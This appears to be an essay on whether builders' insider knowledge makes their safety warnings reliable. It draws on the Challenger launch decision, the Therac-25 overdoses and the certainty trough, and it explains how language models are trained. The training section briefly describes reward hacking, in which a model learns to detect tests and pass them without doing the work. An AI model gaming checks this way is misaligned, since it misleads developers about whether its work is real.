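# Insider Knowledge of AI Systems as a Source of Safety Warnings

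## The claim that builders know a system's risks best

An insider warning is a statement that a technology is dangerous, made by someone who builds, tests or runs it, or recently did. Engineering has a long record of such warnings. In 1986 engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger because cold weather could impair its rubber O-ring seals, and in 2024 current and former staff of AI companies signed an open letter asking for the freedom to speak publicly about the risks of their employers' systems. Many people who hear such a warning cannot judge the technical argument but give it weight because of who is making it.

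Behind that weight lies a claim about knowledge: hands-on work on a system shows how it can fail before outsiders can see it. Outsiders, in this sense, are people without the access that the work brings, so the word covers academics, regulators and independent testers as well as ordinary users. The claim sounds obvious, and for a leaking pump it probably is. Written out as an argument, it has four steps:

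1. Builders see things about the system that outsiders do not see.
2. What they see bears on how the system can fail.
3. They can read it correctly.
4. They will report it truthfully.

Anyone who trusts a warning purely because an insider made it is relying on all four steps. Suppose a listener gives each step an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, but it illustrates how somebody can find every step plausible and still put too much trust in the conclusion. A warning can still be worth hearing even if builders are not the best judges overall, because they may have seen one important thing that nobody else has.

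Against step 1, that builders see more, critics can point out that a large system has no single builder. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), which draws on 87 interviews, gives an example from finance. Banks had long sold securities backed by pools of mortgages and, separately, claims on pools of corporate debt, known as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Then they began putting mortgage securities inside CDOs. At the credit rating agencies, one group rated the mortgage securities, and another took those ratings as given and analysed only the structure on top. There were many insiders, but each group saw only its own layer. MacKenzie calls the combined product "a kind of epistemic orphan". The International Monetary Fund estimated losses on it at $290 billion, the largest single category of loss in the crisis.

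Step 2, the claim that what builders see is relevant to failure, is weaker than it looks because many accidents start outside the machine. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) tried to count deaths connected with computer systems and suspected that purely technical faults cause only a small proportion of them. MacKenzie describes many of the rest as accidents of a wider system that includes people and organisations, but has no great confidence in the numbers. Still, a programmer who knows every line of a program may know very little about the hospital ward where a tired nurse will use it.

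Step 3 fails if builders misjudge their own product, either because they are attached to it or because the available evidence would not let anyone judge it well. The second possibility is the serious one for AI. Step 4, truthful reporting, can fail because insiders have salaries and colleagues to protect and so have a reason to stay silent. They may also have reasons to speak up that have little to do with danger, such as a grievance or a research budget. Insiders themselves worry about this. When the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory gathered 22 leading current and retired members in 1993, one of them, quoted by MacKenzie, predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially if the designs were their own or if they wanted to please someone in Washington.

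### Four kinds of insider knowledge

"She worked on it, so she knows" could refer to several different things a person might know, and the four steps hold much better for some of them than for others.

The simplest kind of insider knowledge is **withheld facts**, information the organisation has but has not published. A car maker's brake tests may show that one model stops badly on wet roads. Anyone who can open the file knows this, including the company's accountant, and outsiders can learn all of it once someone publishes the file. The value of such facts can depend heavily on timing. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American troops in a warehouse at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after the radar of the Patriot defence system failed to track it. According to MacKenzie, the apparent cause was an error of 0.0001 percent in how the software represented time. People working on the system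 had already found the error, and the corrected software arrived a day after the attack.

**Early anomalies** are small irregularities that people notice in daily work before any serious failure. For example, a water pump operator notices that one bearing runs warm on Monday mornings, after the pump has stood idle all weekend, though nothing has broken and no alarm has sounded. The operator knows this from working with the pump and may not know the cause.

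**Understanding of the mechanism** means knowing why the system behaves as it does, well enough to predict when it will stop. An engineer who knows that a certain steel turns brittle in the cold can name a temperature below which a crane hook made from it becomes unsafe, even if no such hook has ever snapped. This kind of knowledge is the most useful for warnings because it applies to conditions nobody has tried yet.

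**Forecasts** are judgements about systems that do not yet exist or events that have not yet happened. A bridge designer makes a forecast when estimating how a span twice as long as any existing one would behave in high wind. A colleague who says that nobody will manage to build such a span within twenty years is also making a forecast.

A person can have one of these without the others because they come from different places. The accountant with the brake file has never touched a brake. The pump operator knows the bearing is warm but knows no metallurgy, and the metallurgist who could explain it has never visited the pump house. Even deep understanding of a mechanism does not guarantee good forecasts about a project that uses it. According to an article in The Independent on the making of the atomic bomb, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate in physics, advised Edward Teller against joining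 the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought working out the bomb's design would not be challenging enough. Wigner understood the physics but misjudged the engineering. The laboratory grew to several thousand people, and a large share of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Listeners can get confused when a speaker mixes different kinds of knowledge. For example, an engineer might report a strange test result that only an insider could have seen, then predict a disaster within five years. Listeners have good reason to believe the engineer about the test, but the prediction needs separate support.

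### Tacit knowledge and what a report leaves out

Of the four kinds, early anomalies are perhaps the hardest to pass on, because noticing them is partly a skill. Sociologists of science call such skill tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy in documents. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be. The usual example is riding a bicycle, since a competent cyclist could not write down instructions that would keep a beginner upright.

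The same thing happens in laboratories. In Fetz and Collins, the sociologist Harry Collins recalls studying scientists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser. He asked what they had read and whom they had spoken to, then compared those whose laser worked with those who had built something that looked like a laser but did not work. Everyone with a working laser had spent time with other people who had one, and none of the others had.

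A worry can lose its basis as it travels up an organisation, even when nobody lies or is careless. Suppose a technician who has handled two hundred valves finds that the latest one turns a little too easily. The inspection form requires a torque reading, and the reading is within tolerance, so the technician records it and adds a remark. In the weekly summary, the supervisor reports that all valves passed and that one technician had a concern. In the monthly summary, the manager reports only that all valves passed. The technician's worry rested entirely on a comparison with the other two hundred valves, which was lost because the form had no box for it.

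This supports the case for listening to builders directly, but it also makes their warnings harder to check. Collins calls this difficulty in science the "experimenter's regress" and explains it in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. A failed attempt to reproduce a result refutes it only if the attempt was competent, and because competence is partly tacit, the two sides can argue about that indefinitely. A manager facing a worried technician has a similar problem, since a technician who says "You would see it if you had worked with these valves" may be right, but a mistaken technician would say it too.

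Tacit knowledge also disappears when people leave, and confidence can rise as it does. In 1958 the United States began a voluntary pause in nuclear testing that lasted three years. Weapon designers had to rely on computer programs instead, and some senior staff left toward the end of the pause. Retired designers told MacKenzie, who wrote this chapter with Spinardi, that trust in the programs grew during those years, and one remarked that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground test examined how the weapons aged as their tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, decayed. It showed that the designers had severely underestimated the effects, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. With no tests to contradict the programs, trust in them might have grown even if every veteran had stayed. But unlike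 most stories about insider doubt, this one includes a physical test that showed the confidence was wrong.

### The certainty trough

MacKenzie had already found a pattern of this kind in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of the guidance systems in American nuclear missiles, when comparing how sure various people were that a missile would land close to its target. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect confidence to rise steadily with closeness to the technology, with the engineers surest and the ignorant most fearful.

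The pattern can be drawn as a graph, with distance from the making of the technology on the horizontal axis and uncertainty on the vertical axis. The people who produced the guidance systems and the accuracy figures were closest, and their uncertainty was fairly high. Uncertainty was low among people further out, who were loyal to the missile programme and used its figures without producing them. It was highest among the most distant group, who were alienated from the programme or committed to a rival technology. This group included politicians who preferred manned bombers, among them Barry Goldwater, who made doubts about missile accuracy an issue in the 1964 presidential campaign. The trough is named for the dip in uncertainty in the middle of the graph, where confidence was highest.

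Makers doubted their work more than its loyal users did because they remembered the judgements behind it. An accuracy figure for a nuclear missile is an inference. Nobody had fired the missiles over the routes they would take in a war, so the makers had to decide how far test flights over other routes could stand in for them. Planners who later used the figure saw only the number. Collins describes this half of the pattern as "distance lends enchantment", which, according to Physics Today, means that science looks more decisive to people further from the work. In interviews with MacKenzie, bomb designers also stressed how far knowledge of a weapon rested on human judgement. MacKenzie adds that they may have had specific reasons for stressing it. One possible reason is that the government must keep employing designers if no document can replace their judgement.

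Applied to a company, the pattern implies that engineers will voice more doubt about a product than the executives who have committed themselves to it and who read summaries of its test results. Among the public, satisfied customers should be about as confident as the executives, and people who dislike the company or its technology should be the most doubtful. The people who decide whether to launch tend to be the most confident, and an engineer's warning can sound to them much like a hostile critic's, even though the two have quite different grounds.

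The evidence for the trough is only suggestive. MacKenzie presents the curve as schematic and says that several pieces of research "suggest" it. It comes from interviews and historical documents, and nobody measured certainty on a common scale. The horizontal axis is also questionable. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post on a discussion group's blog, objects that it mixes closeness to the work with political allegiance. The objection seems right. A bomber enthusiast doubted the missiles because of a prior commitment, and working closer to the guidance laboratory would not obviously have changed that. People also used the same doubts to support different causes. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes a passage of *Inventing Accuracy* that lists people using the uncertainty to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for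 larger warheads.

A more damaging challenge comes from climate science. Lahsen spent time among the scientists who build general circulation models, and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists they work with. These models are computer programs that project how greenhouse gases will change the climate. Makers and users were hard to tell apart, because many groups contribute to a model, but the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings. This counts directly against step 3, that builders can correctly interpret what they see.

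The trough describes who has doubts, but it does not show whether those doubts are justified. No war ever tested the missile figures, so nobody can say whether the engineers doubted them too much or too little. Doubt is also different from alarm, since an engineer who is unsure of a figure could just as easily believe the true value is better as believe it is worse. The missile study does not show how the pattern looks inside an AI company either, and the University of Edinburgh's *Donald MacKenzie* page describes MacKenzie's research on AI models as only beginning. The trough does support the modest inference that an executive's confidence is poor evidence that the engineers share it.

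### How an AI model is made, and what its makers can know

Everything so far concerns machines that people designed part by part. Frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that make the most capable AI models, train their systems instead.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, is a mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. How it calculates these probabilities depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so at first the output is gibberish.

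Engineers then run a training program. It feeds in a passage of real text and checks what probability *p* the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error, or loss, is −log *p*. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9 (using natural logarithms), and if it gave 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. Calculus supplies, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves every parameter slightly that way:

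new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient of the loss)

The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To predict text well, a model has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, and no engineer puts these in by hand.

A further stage of training shapes the model's behavior. Human raters, another model or an automatic check score the model's answers, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For computer code, the check may simply be whether the code passes a set of tests. Developers can end up rewarding something other than what they wanted. If they want working code but reward code that passes the tests, the model may come to produce code that detects the tests and passes them without doing the job. This is a small example of misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

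Engineers write the training program, choose the data and decide what to reward, but they do not write the model's behaviour. A finished model will usually follow instructions in plain English, but this tendency comes from training, and no line of code guarantees it. When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can in principle trace it to the line responsible. Any given behaviour of a model depends on vast numbers of parameters acting together, so even its makers cannot explain or predict what it does by reading them. This makes the model an opaque system. Interpretability research, which tries to explain behaviour from a model's internal activity, has made partial progress.

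This casts doubt on whether builders understand the mechanism. The engineer with the crane hook knew that temperature mattered and had a theory that gave a threshold. Suppose that a lab's staff make 10,000 dangerous requests of a model and it refuses every one. They have no comparable theory to identify the wording or situation in which it would comply, so they have to rely on statistics. If the trials are independent, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures if users make a million such requests. That bound holds only for requests like the ones in the test, whereas an engineer who understood the mechanism could predict what would happen outside the tested conditions.

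Builders know what data they used and what they rewarded, which outsiders usually do not, so they can make better guesses about where a behaviour came from. But these are still guesses, and a lab employee's explanation of why a system did something is much less reliable than a report of what it did.

Opacity matters far less for the second kind of statement. An unpublished test result is a fact even if nobody can explain it, and a colleague can read it without understanding the model's parameters. People who work all day with an internal model, one that the lab uses or tests but has not released, will also see its odd behaviour before anyone else can. Insiders therefore still know things that outsiders do not. Opacity does make odd behaviour harder to interpret, because without a theory of the mechanism nobody can easily tell a harmless quirk from the first sign of something serious. The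 insiders' advantage also shrinks on release, when millions of people begin trying things that the lab's staff never thought of.

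## The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold, but their own managers overruled them. Theirs is probably the best-known insider warning in engineering. The Hedgehog Review's *Speaking Truth to Power* gives the usual reading, which is that Thiokol made the parts that failed, so its engineers "might be expected to know how their products would react".

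The engineers were right about the danger, but they only partly understood the joint that failed, even though people had designed every piece of it. For years, many of the engineers had agreed that it was safe to fly.

### The joint and its seals

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which workers assembled by stacking steel segments. In *Representation and Misrepresentation*, Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly and colleagues compare a booster to a stack of coffee cups, with flexible rings to stop leaks where each cup sits inside the next. Each joint between segments had two of these rings, called O-rings. The primary ring, nearer the fuel, had to hold back gas at about 1,000 pounds per square inch. The secondary ring was a backup, and a layer of putty was supposed to protect both from the heat.

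In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joints opened by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 millimetres), although Thiokol's designers had expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze them tighter. The joints opened because the steel wall bulged while the thicker joints stayed stiff. The rubber seal therefore had to spring out to fill a widening gap within a fraction of a second, and cold rubber springs back slowly.

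The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that Thiokol's engineers did not think this result showed a serious problem. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the contract, thought it did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In 1979 he took the measurements to two companies that made O-rings. Staff at one said the gap was larger than any they had seen and suggested considering a different type of seal. According to Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, the other company replied that O-rings were not meant for such a use and that it could give no advice (Feynman 1987).

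This complicates the usual lesson drawn from the case. The company that designed the joint was slower to accept the flaw than its customer. The seal makers had not designed the joint, but they recognised the problem when someone described it to them because they knew O-rings.

### How the damage came to seem normal

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches in a field joint, one of the joints that workers put together at the launch site. Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the rings, but NASA did not discuss the damage at its senior review before the next flight.

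At the end of 1982 Marshall stopped counting the secondary ring as a dependable backup, because the joint could open enough to leave the ring too loose to seal. The official assessment was now that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA waived its rule requiring a backup, and managers at both organisations kept assuming that the secondary ring would usually work.

After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not go deeper than 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, so Thiokol and NASA accepted some erosion on future flights. In a later version of this argument, officials claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third as deep as it would need to go to break the seal. Feynman attacks this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He points out that if a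 beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, inspected the boosters afterwards and found that hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two field joints and turned the grease behind it jet black. The next month Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made such leaks more likely, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". The 18-page analysis was cut to a single page that did not mention temperature before it reached NASA's most senior review.

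Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back. Engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and moved the plates apart at roughly the speed a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

The engineers understood the mechanism well enough to know that colder was worse, but not well enough to identify a safe temperature. Taken literally, their understanding implied that joints would leak badly at 75°F, but shuttles had flown at that temperature and returned. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the plates had no gas behind the ring, whereas in flight the gas pressure helps push the ring into the gap.

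Boisjoly was most alarmed by the damage to a nozzle joint, at the lower end of a booster, that Thiokol took apart in June 1985. The flight had launched on a warm day, at 75°F. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint survived, and that failure would cost lives. The Online Ethics Center's copy of the memo shows that it also went to Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project at Thiokol.

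Thiokol set up a task force in August. In October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" because other departments kept delaying the work. In December Ebeling told colleagues on the task force that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. He later testified that he had not said so to the right people. That same month Brian Russell, another engineer on the task force, asked McDonald to have the problem marked as closed in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had solved it. McDonald passed the request on to NASA. When the commission later asked Russell why he had made the request, he said he had been told to.

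The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls this process the normalisation of deviance. When damage exceeded expectations, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters studied it, found technical grounds for accepting it, and treated the new level as the baseline for the next flight. In her account, nobody had to break a rule or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The engineers took part by writing many of the analyses that made the risk look acceptable.

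The commission's evidence supports much of Vaughan's account. A Thiokol engineer wrote the 1982 justification for flying with only one reliable ring, and Boisjoly himself testified that some of the test results had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. The account fits the last six months before the launch less well. Boisjoly's July memo described the accepted position as a mistake, and by December Ebeling wanted shipments to stop. Still, the case shows that people who work close to a system are well placed to notice small irregularities but can also easily get used to them because they see them every day.

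### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah, then telephoned McDonald, who was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald arranged a teleconference with Marshall and asked that the engineers, not the programme managers, decide what to recommend.

The main discussion began at 8:45 that evening. Boisjoly and others explained that cold would harden the O-rings and make them seal more slowly, and Lund presented their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F. According to testimony collected by the Presidential Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing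 a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He asked whether NASA was supposed to wait until April, though witnesses remembered his words differently.

Mulloy had a case. The 53°F figure was only the temperature of the coldest previous flight, and nobody could show that 52°F was dangerous. Soot had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. A full-size ring had sealed at 30°F in two tests, although in a special rig and not a real booster joint. When asked to put a number on his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. He could only report that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and that the leak on the cold one had been much worse.

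Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad for them, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw they were persuading nobody. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund and two other managers agreed to recommend the launch. One of them, Joseph Kilminster, read out the new recommendation on the call at around 11 p.m. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

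In Florida, McDonald argued with Mulloy throughout the break. He testified that he could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature at which anyone had claimed the motor was qualified. He refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation to launch, and Kilminster signed it in Utah instead. Mulloy told the commission that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster normally signed such documents. McDonald also warned that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

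Even his position was easy to misread. Just before the break, he had asked Kilminster to bear in mind Hardy's remark that the secondary ring would be in position to seal if the primary leaked. Hardy took the request as an argument for launching.

The launch director and three other senior NASA officials, who had final authority over the launch, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have gone ahead if he had known. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off. A field joint near the bottom of the right booster leaked, and the Presidential Commission found no sign that any other part of the shuttle contributed to its loss.

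### What the temperature record showed

The people on the teleconference had better evidence available than they used. Seven earlier flights had field-joint damage, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest of these flights each had two damaged joints. On a chart of these seven flights alone, damage seems about as likely on a warm day as on a cold one. The introduction to a statistical paper on the accident, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, describes the points as forming a U. People had left the undamaged flights off because they thought those flights gave no information about temperature.

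In fact the undamaged flights carry most of it. A chart of failures can show how many happened in the cold, but not how many cold flights escaped. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights for which inspectors could examine the boosters:

| Joint temperature | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

Every cold flight had damage, compared with about one in six warm flights. The commission reported damage on 3 of 20 warm flights, apparently because it included a flight whose boosters sank at sea before anyone could inspect them.

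Suppose temperature made no difference, so that the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 23. The chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 = 1/253

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the data. The damage also had a rival explanation. Before each launch, workers checked the seals by forcing air into the joint, which could blow holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. In early 1984 NASA raised the pressure of this check on the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, and damage became more common. All four cold flights came after the change.

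The effect of cold remains when the commission's flight-by-flight table is used to allow for the difference in pressure. Among the 15 flights that had the higher pressure on all their field joints, damage occurred on all 4 cold flights and 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of a split that lopsided would be 1 in 91. The effect applies only to field joints, though. Nozzle joints often suffered damage on warm flights too, which may be why temperature did not stand out to people who were thinking about all the damage together.

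The paper that Cherry excerpts is a 1989 reanalysis by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. They used logistic regression, which assumes that the odds of damage change by a constant factor with each degree:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × temperature

Here *p* is the probability of damage, and the data determine *a* and *b*. They combined this with estimates of how often damage would cause a joint to fail completely, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 31°F at 13 per cent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. The launch-day estimate extrapolates the curve to 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, so the exact number deserves little weight. But even a risk several times smaller would have been a very good reason to wait.

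### The dispute over the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of data, blames the engineers' presentation. According to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*, he complains that they arranged the O-ring data by launch date instead of by temperature. His own graph plots the data by temperature, and damage clearly rises towards the cold end. One admirer, in AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design*, says this graph would have saved the astronauts.

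Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues reject the criticism. They say that Tufte's graph uses temperatures the engineers did not have that night and treats O-ring temperature and air temperature as the same. They also say that Tefte misunderstood the engineers' argument, which did not rest on a trend across all flights. The engineers had seen hot gas get past a ring at 53°F, had asked for data that would explain why and had not received it, and now faced a launch far colder than any before. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct here, but he had given much the same account in his 1986 testimony to the commission, long before Tufte's criticism appeared.

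Tufte is right that the full record would have made a stronger argument. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had analysed it, though Thiokol had a year to do so after the cold flight. But the claim that one graph would have saved the crew is too strong. Mulloy could have replied that the graph included no flight near 31°F and that rings had sealed at 30°F in tests.

Drawing up the table above took no experience with rockets, which matters for the claim that builders know best. Anyone with the inspection reports and the launch temperatures could have done it, and the commission, most of whose members had never worked on a booster, made the comparison within months. Boisjoly had something closer to tacit knowledge. He had seen the black grease from both flights and judged that cold made the difference. He was right, but he could not pass on that judgement to managers who wanted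 a number.

### How the burden of proof shifted

Contractors normally had to show NASA that their equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof was reversed on the night of 27 January. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund said, and he admitted that he had noticed the change only days later.

The reversal mattered because the evidence was too weak to meet either standard. If the chance of catastrophe really was 13 per cent, nobody could have proved that the joint would fail, since it would probably have held, but nobody could have shown that it was safe either. When the evidence meets neither standard, the side that has to prove its case loses, so the decision depends on which side that is.

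Feynman made a related point when he questioned Boisjoly. Five of the shuttle's six field joints held in the cold, so if Boisjoly had somehow "proved" that night that they would all fail, he would have been wrong. An accurate warning could only have been about a probability, but Thiokol's managers treated anything less than proof as inconclusive.

Witnesses disagreed about what caused the shift. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. Lund said Marshall had never challenged Thiokol that way before and that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

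One reasonable defense of NASA is that a machine as complicated as the shuttle might never have flown if any engineer could stop a launch by saying that nobody had proved it safe. But whether such an objection should stop a launch surely depends on the consequences of waiting. In a first, shorter call that evening, Thiokol had favored delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Even with the stricter 53°F limit, NASA would have been weighing a delay of uncertain length against the lives of seven people.

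### The odds that engineers and managers gave

Feynman wanted to know whether engineers and managers also disagreed about risks beyond the boosters. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in about 300 years of daily launches.

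These figures came from individual sources rather than a survey. One source was Louis Ullian, the range safety officer. He had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it headed for a city. Ullian looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for better parts and inspection, he estimated the chance of failure at about 1 in 100. NASA officials told him it was 1 in 100,000.

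Feynman also ran a small test at Marshall. He asked three engineers and one manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that an engine failure would ruin a flight. The engineers all wrote something close to 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said that success was 100 per cent certain, less a tiny amount, which he then put at 1 in 100,000. Four people in one room is a very small sample, and their estimates covered only the engines.

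Later history supports the engineers on the overall risk. NASA flew 135 missions before the programme ended in 2011 and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. If management's figure had been correct, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The record is much weaker evidence about the engines. No engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle, but even if the risk had been 1 in 200 per flight, the chance of flying 135 missions without such a loss would have been about even.

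Feynman's engine figures also complicate the contrast between engineers and managers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer consulting for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. The managers' confidence fits the certainty trough, but among the engineers, those at the company that built the engines gave the lowest estimate.

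## The Therac-25 radiation machine, whose makers denied a fault that users had found

Thiokol's engineers knew about the O-ring problem long before most people did, but the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, was among the last to accept that anything was wrong. The machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly told hospitals that overdoses were impossible, until staff at a hospital in Texas worked out how to produce one on demand.

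The main account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how AECL had developed the software, and inferred much of it from letters.

### What AECL changed from earlier machines

The Therac-25 had two modes. For tumours near the surface, it fired electrons at the patient, and magnets swept the beam back and forth to spread it out. For deeper tumours, it made X-rays by firing electrons at a target. This took a beam about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable, which had to turn the right parts into the beam. If the strong beam came on with the wrong parts in place, it could badly injure the patient.

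AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. Both were older designs with a computer added for convenience, and they could run without it. They also kept their hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when something is out of place. On the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these checks into software and left out some of the hardware.

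One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20, which its quality assurance manager apparently did not know. The programmer left AECL in 1986, and the employees questioned in a later lawsuit could not describe the programmer's training or experience.

### The safety figures

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a feared event back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They counted a computer mistake only if it came from faulty hardware or random interference. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, they put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, or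 1 in 250 million. They did not justify either number.

Such figures might even be reasonable for hardware. But the total risk is roughly a sum:

chance of overdose ≈ chance through hardware + chance through software

Suppose, for illustration, that the software alone could cause an overdose once in 100,000 treatments. The total risk would then be about 1 in 100,000, however small the hardware risk became. AECL had calculated the small hardware risk but omitted the software risk, which its own design had made more important.

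In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) says that every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years involved a risk assessment that had convinced decision-makers the accident could not happen. She looked only at accidents, so her observation does not show how often such assessments are right.

### Six overdoses and AECL's answers

AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment delivered about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

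| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose and injury | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 rads; the patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | Said the suspected fault was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads; severe hip damage | Suspected a faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Dose unknown; the patient needed skin grafts | Said an overdose was impossible |
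| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads; the patient died five months later | Said an overdose was impossible |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 rads in the hospital's test; the patient died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault with the hospital's help |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads; the patient, already terminally ill, died in April | Found a second software error |

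After the first accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. AECL later wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the incident before March 1986, "although some rather odd questions had been posed by Tim Still", but the patient had filed a lawsuit in November 1985.

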